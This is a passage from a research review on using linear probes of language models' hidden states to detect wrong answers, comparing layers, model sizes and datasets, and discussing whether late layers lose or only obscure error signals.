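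For LLaMA-2-7B, the best layer was about 14 for predicting errors and 30 or 31 for predicting disagreement. But the two layer comparisons also used different probes and had no dataset in common, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best layers were nearly the same, at about 20 for errors on WebQuestions and, for disagreement, 22 on TriviaQA and 19 on NQ-Open. A cleaner test would keep the model, questions, token and probe the same and change only the labels.

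### Whether the signal is lost or only hard to read

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last few layers discard signs of uncertainty because predicting the next token does not require them. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that the middle layers represent abstract meaning and the layers near the output bring back details of wording.

Some evidence supports these ideas indirectly. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers often provide better features than the final one for a wide range of language tasks, so the pattern is not specific to errors. Wang and colleagues trained probes to sort descriptions of things into 14 categories, such as athlete, building and film. The probes scored 0.839 at the layer selected by their rule and 0.775 three layers later. On the simpler task of sorting news articles by topic, the score was 0.983 at both layers.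 When they trained probes to classify images from the layers of a vision transformer, accuracy rose all the way to the final block. An image classifier has to make the class easy to read at the end, whereas a language model has to do this only for the next token.

None of these results shows that the information is gone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost always produce different final hidden states in standard transformer language models. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU and pooling examples in which the representations of a car and a scooter became identical.

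If the final hidden state determines the text, it also determines the hidden states in all earlier layers, because the model computes them from the text. The total variation distance between the distributions of hidden states for right and wrong answers then cannot shrink with depth, and an ideal monitor of the last hidden layer would be as good as an ideal monitor of any other layer. Real probes are far from ideal, and a hidden state can contain information in a form they cannot use. Similarly, the text of a question and answer determines whether the answer is right, but a weighted sum of its letters would not reveal it.

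A signal can become harder to read in later layers without disappearing. Suppose that values along one direction in a middle layer average 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A probe of this direction has an AUROC of 0.76. If later layers add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation becomes √5 ≈ 2.24, and the AUROC falls to 0.62. If the added variation also appears in other directions, a probe could subtract it and recover the AUROC of 0.76, but it would have to learn to do this from a few thousand examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

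A linear probe of an unmodified model can also underestimate how well the model can help to detect its own errors. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trained vectors into the model's input and train a linear probe together with these vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical questions. The inserted vectors change what the model computes, so the improvement doesn't show that the original hidden states contained the same signal in a readable form.

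The present evidence suggests that error signals become harder to read in the late layers rather than being discarded. Either way, an engineer with a simple probe and limited data should test earlier layers too.

### Larger models and longer answers

The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their method to work even better on models with hundreds of billions. When they compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the AUROC rose with size on the professional questions of MMLU-Pro but stayed about the same on WebQuestions. The linear probes of Mrykhin and Malykh show no consistent improvement with size:

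| Dataset | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.737 |

The decline on GSM8K may come from a shortage of wrong answers to train the probe on. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B solves 94.5% of these problems. At that rate, the 6,473 training problems that Mrykhin and Malykh used would yield only about 350 wrong answers. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes on any fixed set of questions, so training their probes will require harder questions.

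The tasks were also short. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens and summaries to 130, while current models may write many thousands of tokens to solve one problem. A single label for a text that long would do little to locate an error, and it would be harder to choose which token to examine. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not expect their probe to detect mistakes in reasoning or errors learned from false training data, because the model may show no uncertainty about them.

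Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, which include the strongest ones. They can instead feed a closed model's answer into an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. Mrykhin and Malykh tried this with open models on trivia questions. The largest detector, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best, even for answers from other models. Smaller detectors did worse on the answers of stronger models, which limits this approach when no open model is as capable as the model being checked.

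Developers with access to the hidden states can test each layer of their own model instead of relying on a layer number from another model. Wang and colleagues took about 30 seconds to train a probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compute its validation loss. Choosing the layer with the lowest loss gave an average AUROC of 0.725 in question answering, the same as their own rule.
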